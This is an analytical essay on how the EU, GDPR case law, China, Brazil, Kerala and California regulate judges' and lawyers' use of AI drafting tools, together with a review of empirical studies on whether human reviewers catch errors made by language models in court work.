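The duties for court tools do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because companies still lacked the technical standards and guidelines they needed to comply. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems listed in Annex III. Until then, a European court can use a drafting tool without meeting Article 14, though other laws still apply.

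### When a signature does not make a decision human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to avoid decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

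A court would most likely need to rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. A legislature could therefore let a system decide small claims first and a judge hear complaints afterwards, the arrangement Vos suggested for personal injury damages. The law would have to give people at least a right to human intervention, a chance to give their side and a way to challenge the result.

In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee merely approves whatever the machine produces. In their view, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

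The main ruling on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts, and sells these scores to lenders. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

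The Court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the score itself. SCHUFA's processing was plainly automated. The Court considered the effect significant because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

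The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have no duty to give one, and the bank wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling to mean that bank staff made no difference, because they followed the score almost every time. That fairly describes the result, but the Court never examined how carefully staff reviewed applications. It treated the earlier scoring step as the decision. It also stressed that three parties were involved, with the information split between two of them. That information gap may not exist when a model drafts a judgment inside a court and a judge of the same court signs it.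 The ruling supports looking at who actually determined the result, but the Court has not yet extended it to a judge's signature.

Article 22 may change, though its original wording still applies. The European Commission proposed rewording it as part of a reform of EU digital law, and the digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that it would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' position left out the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

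### Rules for judges in China, Brazil and Kerala

The EU's two laws cover many kinds of organisation, from banks to border police. Court authorities in China, Brazil and the Indian state of Kerala wrote rules specifically for judges, each with a different way of keeping the decision with a human.

China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release. Under the opinion, AI may not make decisions in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI results can serve only as a reference, and the people who judge a case remain responsible for the ruling. Judges can also decline to use an AI tool or stop using it at any time.

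The opinion is a policy document for the courts, not a statute, and its main purpose is to promote AI. The uses it supports include software that warns when a ruling departs from the usual pattern. A judge who is free to ignore such a warning may still find it easier to comply, especially if a supervisor can also see it.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution allows judges and staff to use generative AI for support, but not as an autonomous decision-maker. The judge must guide the tool, then interpret, verify and review what it produces, and remains fully responsible for the decision. The judge may choose whether to mention AI in the judgment, but the court's internal system must automatically record any use of AI to help write a ruling, so that the court can monitor and audit it.

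The resolution also sorts tools by risk, and it treats drafting differently than the EU does. In Brazil, a tool that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk. A tool that produces supporting text for a judgment is low-risk, provided that the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version. The classification therefore depends partly on what the judge does, whereas in the EU a drafting tool stays high-risk even if the judge checks every line. Brazil's approach makes better sense for a careful judge, but it relies on her being careful, which nobody can know when the court buys the tool.

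Kerala's High Court issued the strictest policy in July 2025, for the judges, staff and interns of the state's trial courts. They may not use AI to arrive at findings, relief, orders or judgments under any circumstances. For other tasks they may use only approved tools, under human supervision, and a translator or judge must verify any AI translation. Courts must record each use, including the tool and how a human verified the result. Anyone who breaks the policy may face disciplinary action. The policy does not cover the High Court's own judges, although they hear appeals from the trial courts.

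### California's SB 574

California's Senate Bill 574 passed its final votes 75–0 in the Assembly and 39–0 in the Senate, became law on 30 September 2026, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. On judges' use of AI, the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), only requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to "publicly revisit" its advisory standard. It gives judges no duties, although the bill's title names judicial officers as well as attorneys and arbitrators, and *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) lists judges among the people to whom the bill applies.

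An earlier version of the bill would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes an amendment that replaced this duty with a review of the standard every two years. The final law requires a review but sets no interval. Meanwhile, the Los Angeles court was testing an AI clerk for judges, built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

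California lawyers will have to disclose their use of generative AI to the court for all documents they submit, although judges need not disclose its use in their rulings. Lawyers must also take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct errors, and must keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorised people can access.

The law forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI but doesn't define delegation. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), by the Governor of California, describes the rule as a ban on "fully handing over" core work such as drafting briefs. The word "fully" is not in the statute, but this reading is reasonable because the statute's next sentence regulates lawyers who use AI "to assist". The law firm Holland & Knight, which Carolino quotes, also thinks AI may help with research and drafting as long as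 lawyers remain responsible for the legal judgement.

The rule on citations is much clearer. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must have "personally verified" every citation in it, whether the citation came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or an old brief. Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s SB 574* criticised an earlier draft because a lawyer could break the rule even if every citation was correct, and because barring lawyers from delegating the checking could raise the cost of legal services. The legislature then loosened the wording a little. CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) shows that "read and verified" became "verified", and "the attorney" became "an attorney", so another lawyer responsible for the filing can now do the checking. That lawyer probably still has to read a case to verify what it decided.

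A California lawyer can avoid a sanction for a false citation under the section that contains the citation rule by withdrawing or correcting the challenged filing within 21 days, even when the judge raised the problem. The State Bar may still discipline the lawyer. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had no such grace period under the federal rule. The citation rule also seems to leave out self-represented litigants, since it depends on a responsible attorney.

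The strictest wording applies to arbitrators, who may not delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI and must tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. These rules may stop the American Arbitration Association from offering its AI arbitrator in California. The association opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. The Daily Journal wrote that an earlier version would make the service "virtually unusable", and Reed Smith (2026) reached a similar conclusion about arbitrations based in the state.

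The statute is better read as forbidding the service, although no court has ruled on the question. A human arbitrator edits and signs every award, but by then the system has weighed the evidence and applied the law, which are surely parts of deciding a case. The new section sets no penalty for arbitrators, so a losing party would have to persuade a court that the breach fits an existing ground for setting an award aside.

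### A judge who skims the draft

Suppose the decorator's claim comes before a judge whose court has a language model for drafting decisions. The draft awards him the full £2,400 and leaves out his message about skipping the primer. The judge skims the draft, finds it sensible and signs it without opening the file. The homeowner has to pay £400 that a careful judge would have deducted from the award.

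| Rule | Who is bound | What is reserved for a human | What the human must do | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Providers and the courts that use their tools | The final decision, but only in a recital | Oversee the system, with the means to reject its output | Fines, if the country allows them for courts |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that control personal data, including courts | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions | Take a real part in the decision | Court action; regulators can't supervise judges' decisions |
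| China, 2022 | Courts and judges | Judicial decisions | Treat AI results only as a reference | Ordinary judicial accountability |
| Brazil, 2025 | Courts, judges and staff | Judicial decisions | Guide, interpret, verify and review | Audit and ordinary discipline |
| Kerala, 2025 | Trial judges, staff and interns | Findings, relief, orders and judgments | Supervise and verify permitted uses | Disciplinary action |
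| SB 574, lawyers | Attorneys | The practice of law | Verify output and citations; disclose AI use | Court sanctions or State Bar discipline |
| SB 574, arbitrators | Arbitrators | Every part of the decision | Decide without delegating; disclose outside AI information | No stated penalty |

Kerala's rule is the easiest to apply here. The judge broke it by letting a model produce the findings and the order, and would have broken it even if she had read every message. But the rule makes no exception for careful review, and it prohibits drafts that might save time in undisputed cases.

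In Brazil, she was allowed to use the draft, but she broke the rules by skimming it instead of verifying and properly reviewing it. The Chinese opinion is harder to apply because it sets no minimum amount of checking. She remains responsible for the mistake and arguably treated the draft as more than a reference, but she could reply that she consulted it and agreed with it.

Perhaps nobody violated the AI Act. The provider may have built a tool with a clear button for rejecting drafts, and the court may have trained the reviewer to use it. The homeowner would have a better argument if the court had given the reviewer 60 drafts a day, since a reviewer without time to read them arguably lacks the support that Article 26 requires.

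The GDPR fits her conduct best, because a signature after a skim looks like the token gesture that the data protection authorities had in mind. SCHUFA would help the homeowner if judges in that court accepted the model's result in almost all cases. But a high rate of agreement is ambiguous, because judges who read every file would also agree with a model that was nearly always right. Knowing what judges did with the drafts that were wrong would be more useful, but the homeowner has no access to that information.

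SB 574 would not apply to her, though she would probably have violated it if she were an arbitrator. A lawyer who skimmed a brief written by a model and then filed it would have violated the citation rule even if the brief had no errors.

None of these rules automatically cancels the judgment. Colombia's ruling T-323 comes closer, because it makes a judgment invalid if its reasoning relies on false material from an AI, but this draft contained nothing false about the law and only left out a message. The homeowner would normally have to appeal, but he would first need a reason to suspect that the judge hadn't read the file, and her signature wouldn't give him one. Brazil's automatic record would show that the judge had used AI. It would help him much more if it also showed that she had approved the draft after 90 seconds without opening the text messages, and if he had a right to see the record.

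## Whether human review catches the errors

Most warnings and laws about language models depend on a person noticing when the model is wrong, and researchers have only recently begun to test whether people do. In the most direct test on a court task, reviewers caught most of a model's mistakes but accepted some they would probably have avoided without its help. In the largest trial with real judges, courts resolved more cases with the tool and their judgments looked no worse, but the researchers did not measure how many of the tool's mistakes the judges caught.

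### Why a reviewer might miss an error

Some failures have a simple cause. Judge Wingate's order, for example, was an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. Errors that survive review are harder to explain.

One reason human review can fail is automation bias, or trusting a machine's suggestion too readily. Another is anchoring, in which people's later judgement is pulled towards the first figure or draft they see. Suppose a judge reads a draft that awards the decorator his full £2,400, then finds his message about skipping the primer. She might ignore the message because the draft looks complete, which is automation bias. Or she might deduct only £150, when she would have deducted £400 if she had started from the file, which is anchoring.

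Anchoring can affect judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, among other studies, a 2006 experiment by Birte Englich and colleagues in which irrelevant numbers, even from a throw of dice, influenced the sentences that legal professionals chose.

Errors can be harder to catch when they are rare. If only one draft in 200 contains an invented case, a reviewer may work for weeks without finding one, and each clean draft gives her another reason to read the next one faster. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed a similar effect in 2005 with a laboratory task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed about 7% of the target objects when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

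Even so, better drafts may lead to fewer wrong decisions. Suppose a weak model gets 200 drafts in 1,000 wrong and an alert reviewer catches 90% of them, so 20 get through. If a strong model gets only 20 in 1,000 wrong but a bored reviewer catches just 30% of them, 14 get through. The strong model makes 90% fewer errors than the weak one, but only 30% fewer get through review.

### How judges treat risk scores

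Most research on judges and algorithms concerns risk scores used in bail and sentencing, and it shows little sign of automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of such a score in a real court. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those in cases without a score. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score shrank over the years, whereas people who worry about automation bias would expect it to grow.

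In a study of 62 judges, some made better predictions than the algorithm when they overrode its score, while others made worse ones. The latter did worse partly because they were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which only weakly predicts whether someone will misbehave before trial.

These findings may not carry over to drafts written by a language model. A score leaves the judge to do the rest of the work, but a draft judgment also contains the reasons, so accepting it can save hours. There is also evidence that judges lean heavily on some recommendations. A 1975 study in the same review found that judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on what the prosecutor recommended.

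### The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan

The best evidence about judges and language models comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe JudgeGPT, an assistant they built with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which are now old. It searches about 128,000 judgments and 943 statutes before answering, and its footnotes link to the passages it found.

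The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, from 118 district courts to the three groups in the table. The first group is by far the largest because the academy wanted more judges to get both the tool and the training.

| Group | Judges | Additional logins per judge | Additional prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
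| JudgeGPT with generic training | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| Generic training only | 182 | No access | No access |

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures and practical assignments over three weeks. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and the instructors repeatedly told them to check its output against the sources. The generic course covered law and technology, including the limits and biases of AI, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT.

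Judges given access to JudgeGPT but only generic training mostly did not use it, while those with targeted training were still using it 40 weeks later. But the trial did not compare judges who used AI with judges who used none. In a survey about three months after the courses, roughly 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they often used generative AI, presumably public chatbots. The share was about 13 percentage points higher among judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training.

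#### More cases resolved

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district where 20% of the judges had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in spring 2024 resolved about 1,848 more cases that year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. The trained judges did not report longer hours or a heavier workload.

This result is less certain than the random assignment suggests. The court records cover whole districts and end in December 2024, before the two groups with generic training started their courses. The researchers therefore compared districts with more and fewer early-trained judges, and cannot separate the effect of the tool from that of the training. The share of trained judges in a district also depends on how many volunteered, which the researchers did not randomise. But the districts looked similar before the trial, and the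 increase remained when the researchers left out each region in turn.

The effect also looks too large. If all the additional cases came from the early-trained judges, each would have had to resolve nearly a third more cases than before, using a tool they opened about three times every two weeks. Part of the increase may have come from the 492 judges who received the same tool and training that autumn but whom the estimate does not count as trained. Some of it could also have come from judges working harder after three weeks of lectures and the promise of a trip to Zurich for the most engaged 1%.

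#### No sign of worse judgments

The rate of appeals fell by less than 1% in a district with the typical share of trained judges, though the fall is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections. More litigants might have appealed if judges had rushed, but appeals are a weak test of accuracy. The figures count only appeals within the same district courts, and decisions by the higher courts, which would show whether judges had got the law wrong, may take years. A losing party also has no special reason to appeal over an error that neither side has noticed.

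The researchers also collected about 4,000 judgments that judges submitted through the courses. A language model compared unlabeled judgments written by the same judge before and after the training. It chose the better one based on clarity, facts and legal reasoning. The model chose the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

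This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison covers only 259 judges, and one of the study's tests does not rule out an effect of zero. The model also compared the judgments with each other, not with the case file, so a judgment that left out an inconvenient document could easily have been rated higher.

#### The errors nobody counted

Mehmood and colleagues report how much judges used JudgeGPT, what they thought of it, how many cases their courts resolved and how well the judges wrote. The trial is good evidence that judges will use an AI tool if someone teaches them how, and fair evidence that it helps them work faster. It provides very little evidence on whether judges catch the tool's mistakes, because the researchers do not report how often JudgeGPT gave a judge a wrong answer or how often the judge noticed.

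The chat logs give some cause for concern because about a fifth of the prompts asked JudgeGPT to do the judge's own work, by working out the right decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little input. Colombia's Constitutional Court and Kerala's High Court would not allow judges to ask a language model for a decision in this way. Nearly 60% of the prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about another fifth, the judge had apparently already decided what to say and wanted help writing it.

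A judge may ask JudgeGPT for an opinion and then reject it, so this does not mean that its answers determined the outcome of a fifth of the cases. Targeted training also shifted judges' use of the tool away from open-ended legal questions, where invented law is most likely, and towards improving text and summarising.

The researchers estimate that JudgeGPT saves the court system about $38.50 for every dollar spent, based on the cost of hiring enough additional judges to do the same work. The estimate does not include the cost of wrong judgments. The researchers could start measuring them with their existing data, by finding wrong answers in the chat logs and checking whether the same mistakes appear in the judgments.

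There are other reasons for caution. The researchers evaluated a tool they had helped build, and the plan they registered before the trial did not include the court records. The judges were volunteers in courts with very little research support. A judge in London or Los Angeles who already has assistants and a good database would probably gain less.

### Catching errors in default judgments

A default judgment is a ruling against a party who did not respond to a lawsuit. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County gets up to 30,000 requests a year for such judgments in debt collection cases. Its attorneys have about four minutes to check each file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt collection cases respond, so the other side is rarely there to point out a mistake.

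Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first examined how well the court did without AI. They audited 188 cases in which a company that buys old debts had won a default judgment. The court should have refused 4% of the requests it granted and reduced the amount in 10%. In 32%, there was another kind of error, which the company should have had to correct before getting a judgment. These requests resemble a model's draft, because someone else has prepared the result and a busy reviewer only has to approve it.

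The researchers then built an assistant on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it retrieves pages from the file and picks out the relevant quotations and tables. It looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find. It then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the passages that remain.

They tested it with 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Students randomly assigned the assistant judged about 94% of the requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others. They also took less time, roughly 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49.

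This experiment, unlike the Pakistani trial, shows what people did when the AI assistant was wrong. Students who used it caught most of its bad recommendations. But students without it did slightly better on those questions, so some who used it must have made errors by following it that they would otherwise have avoided. Students still gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone or students without it.

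However, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, not from finding more faults. The table shows how many faults the students found, calculated from the rates Worledge and colleagues report.

| What was wrong | Faults | Found without the assistant | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment unproven, or the claim too old | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address missing or unproven | 19 | 13 | 12 |
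| Request for more than the original complaint asked for | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Amount of the debt unproven | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Ownership of the debt unproven | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant made a big difference to one kind of fault, where the company asked for more money than it had claimed at the start. But half of the faults in the record of who owned the debt, which takes more reasoning to check, got through with or without the assistant. Each row has so few faults that a difference of one or two could easily be chance.

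The students were also new to the work and used the assistant for a single session. Court staff with months of experience might catch more of its errors, or might come to trust it and catch fewer. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court, which should help settle this.

### Faster reading when the AI is right

Another experiment can easily be misread as evidence that review works. For *Building a Better Lawyer*, a 2024 Harvard discussion paper, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues recruited 206 students from nine American law schools in early 2022. Each student read three real complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. The researchers randomly gave them a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither.

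Students with only the highlighting took just under 16 minutes on average, about 30% less than the 22 minutes taken by students without AI. The summary alone saved no time, and the two together saved less than the highlighting alone. All four groups answered about 85% to 88% of the factual questions correctly. Students did no better on questions whose answers the highlighting had marked, so it didn't help by pointing to the answers, and it isn't fully clear why it did help.

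But these students saw only good AI output. Of the 100 complaints available, 58 had summaries that two lawyers both judged fit to publish, and the researchers used only complaints from that group. The other 42 would have been a better test of whether people notice errors.

Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same tool that came closer to testing human review. Two legally trained employees checked AI summaries for correctness and good writing. Highlighting cut their average time from 148 seconds to 83 and increased their trust in the summaries. The highlighting may have helped them check more efficiently, or it may have led them to check less. The study had no numerical measure of quality that could show which happened.

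### Human-washing

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that weak review can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. A rule requiring oversight then makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts blame for the tool's errors to the official who was supposed to catch them, and away from the agency that bought the tool and the company that sold it.

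The Los Angeles experiment partly answers Green, since the students caught most of the assistant's errors and made fewer mistakes overall. But they had a checklist, links to the evidence and ten minutes per case, which many real reviewers lack. Green's proposed remedy would still apply if people sometimes catch errors, since it would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that the tool is suitable and that its plan for human oversight works. Few British courts could show that now, because the public evaluations of their tools did not cover oversight.

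Public opinion may not push courts to make human review more thorough. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. People considered a decision by an algorithm alone less fair than one by a human. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, the gap disappeared overall, even when the review was minimal. It closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

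People don't seem to value a careful review more than a token one, so a court can make a bad system look fair, without losing public trust, by having a judge glance at its output. Chen and colleagues call this danger "human-washing". *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Hermstrüwer, 2026), a summary of a talk on the experiments, explains that some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one. Real litigants usually get even less information, because they see only the judge's signature.

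A more charitable explanation may be that people want someone who can step in and who must answer for the decision, and even a brief review gives them that. This is reasonable to want, but it does not make the decision more accurate. The participants were also rating other people's cases, and someone who had just lost £400 might care more than they did about how long the judge spent on the file.

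### What seems to make review work better

Targeted training has the best evidence, though it concerns how judges use a tool, not how many errors they catch. The judges in Pakistan who learned to use JudgeGPT used it more often for tasks that are easy to check. For example, a judge who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph can check the result because she knows what it should say. Such training isn't yet routine for American federal judges.

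The case for source links is good but less direct. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations from an AI made people more likely to accept its wrong answers, while evidence they could check made them less likely to. Their own experiment can't confirm this, because every student who had the assistant also had the links. Links also lead only to what the model found. If the model misses the decorator's message about the primer and the draft says there is no evidence of bad workmanship, no link will take the judge to that message.

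More time probably helps, but none of these experiments varied the time alone. In a random sample of more than 90 requests for default judgment, the Los Angeles court had refused none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had faults serious enough to require refusal. Students without the assistant reviewed 11 requests with faults that serious and rejected eight. The court had about four minutes per case, which is too little to read 55 pages properly, with or without AI. The students had up to ten minutes, but they also had a checklist, recent training and the knowledge that they were in a study. The checklist may have mattered as much as the time.

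A faster tool gives reviewers more time to check for errors only if the court lets them spend the saved time on review. The Pakistani courts seem to have used it to resolve more cases, which is understandable given their backlog. A court that mainly wants fewer errors would have to set aside some of the saved time for checking.

Deciding before seeing the draft is a plausible safeguard against anchoring, though none of these experiments tested it. A judge who has already written "£2,000, because the hall was badly done" will notice that a draft for £2,400 differs from her figure, and will want to know why. Reading the file first takes time, which is probably worthwhile when someone's liberty or home is at stake but harder to justify for an undisputed bill.

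Courts could also test the judges who review drafts by giving them drafts with deliberate errors. These drafts would be based on closed cases so that no litigant is at risk. It is unknown whether such tests would keep judges alert, but they would at least show a court what share of wrong drafts its judges send back.

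## Whether a human judge is still needed if the model applies the law accurately

In two experiments, language models followed the law more closely than American federal judges who had decided the same case. If that holds for real cases, requiring a judge to check every result could slow courts without making them more accurate.

### The war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had already given to 31 federal judges. The appeal closely followed a real case from the war in Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes because he had supported an army that attacked civilians. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

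Spamann and Klöhn varied the earlier ruling that judges received and the identity of the defendant. Some judges received a ruling that supported the conviction because it required no such proof, while others received one that did require it. Neither ruling was binding, but judges normally give such rulings weight. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. His character was supposed to be legally irrelevant.

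Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report. The table also includes 91 students who had taken the same test.

| Defendant | Earlier ruling supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
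| Sympathetic | Overturning | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The earlier ruling significantly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. When the earlier ruling supported conviction, all of them upheld Vuković's conviction, but only 40% upheld Horvat's.

GPT-4o still often failed to follow precedent. It upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the earlier ruling supported overturning them, perhaps because most real appeals fail and its training text reflects that. The judges' figures are also rough because each row covers only about eight judges. When the researchers later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 produced a different result.

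Prompting did little to make GPT-4o decide like the judges. When the researchers told it that real judges consider sympathy, its decisions still showed no significant sympathy effect. They also told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and sometimes should look beyond formal rules. It still upheld the conviction and defended the rule with policy arguments.

Posner and Saran repeated the test 14 times with other models or settings, and 12 of the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. A few of the newer models did favour the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the details about character because it had to work from summaries of the longest documents. That explanation doesn't fit their design, because those details were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

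### The car accident

For their second study, Posner and Saran chose a much more ordinary case, which 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A woman was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

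Half of GPT-5's runs used a Wyoming court, where the rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. The other half used a South Dakota court, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In the experiment, the state where both people lived counted as having that relationship.

GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs and invented no law. The judges gave the expected answer 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

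The 52% combines two very different results. Under Wyoming's rule, 10 of 13 judges gave the expected answer, but under South Dakota's standard only 22 of 48 did. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard has a single right answer, since it lets a judge weigh several connections to each state. But of the 26 judges who departed from the expected answer under South Dakota's standard, 14 misapplied the test of where the parties lived, typically by considering where they lived after the accident.

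Other judges may have disliked the limit on damages. Only 31% applied Kansas law, though 46% would have if every judge had given the expected answer. The difference could be chance in such a small group, but it would make sense if some judges thought it unjust to take $500,000 from a badly injured woman.

### The case against mandatory review

An opponent of mandatory review can use these results to argue that review does more harm than good if a model is accurate enough. Models apply the law more consistently than judges do, and a judge who can change a model's answer will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Litigants also suffer while they wait for the judge.

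#### Are models more consistent?

The best models can probably apply a clear rule accurately to settled facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both made no errors in the car accident case. But the models received another judge's findings of fact, both sides' arguments and the text of every source cited. In most real cases, somebody has to work out what happened and often find the law as well. In a legal research test from earlier in 2026, the best model gave fully acceptable answers to fewer than half of the questions.

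One appeal and one car accident are also a tiny sample of what courts do. A county court can hear evictions, unpaid invoices and fence disputes, in which tenants and neighbours may contradict each other. Accuracy is hard to measure in such cases. In a mock trial described in UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as jurors and acquitted a teenager of robbery. The judge in the real case had found him guilty, but the disagreement alone can't show who was right.

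Salinas (2026) argues that two opposing answers to a hard legal question can both be good if each meets professional standards. A model could give the same answer every time without that answer being better than the alternative. Posner and Saran cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models changed their answers to up to half of the legal questions, even when the wording stayed the same.

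The opponent's best evidence comes from a narrower task, setting bail. New York judges are supposed to base bail decisions only on whether a defendant will fail to return to court. In a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Posner and Saran discuss, a statistical model predicted failures to return much better than judges did. Using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. But few areas of law involve a single question that later events can answer.

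#### Do human changes add error?

Human reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct, and this risk grows as models improve. Suppose a model gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones but makes a share *s* of the right ones wrong. Review reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Human review can make a court less accurate if the model rarely errs. A reviewer might, for example, correct 60% of the model's wrong decisions and spoil 2% of its right ones. If the model gets 100 decisions in 1,000 wrong, she corrects 60 and spoils 18, which reduces the errors to 58. If it gets only 10 wrong, she corrects 6 and spoils about 20, which raises the errors to about 24.

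The few available measurements favour review for now. In the Los Angeles experiment on default judgments, students with the AI assistant were mostly more accurate than the assistant alone, but reviewers would have fewer errors to correct with a stronger model. A court could require reviewers to write down why they changed a result, which would discourage changes based on a hunch. It would also have to measure *c* and *s*, which requires cases with known answers.

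The calculation counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. A reviewer who changes twenty correct awards so that each is wrong by £50, but stops one family from losing its home, has probably done more good than harm.

#### Does delay harm litigants?

Delay often harms the person who is in the right. A decorator with a good claim for £2,000 can't use that money to pay his bills until someone decides the case. An asylum seeker may be unable to plan a life while waiting.

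But this is a reason to spend less time reviewing cases where a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, not to drop review when a wrong order would deport someone. Much of the delay in courts also comes before anyone writes a decision, while parties exchange documents and wait for a hearing date, so removing the final check would eliminate only part of it.

### Whether following the rules is good judging

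Posner and Saran think GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the federal judges, because it decided like the students and few people would want students as judges. This inference is weak, because a student may be better than a judge at following a precedent in a timed exercise and much worse at questioning a witness or managing a trial. GPT-4o decided like the students, but that doesn't show it shares their weaknesses in other parts of a judge's work.

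The judges may have been lenient towards Horvat because of his nationality rather than out of mercy. He was a Croat and Vuković a Serb, so the experiment can't separate the effect of remorse from the effect of nationality. Sympathy that isn't written into the law tends to favour people whom judges find easy to like. People who make a bad impression have the same right to a correct ruling, and strict rule-following protects them best.

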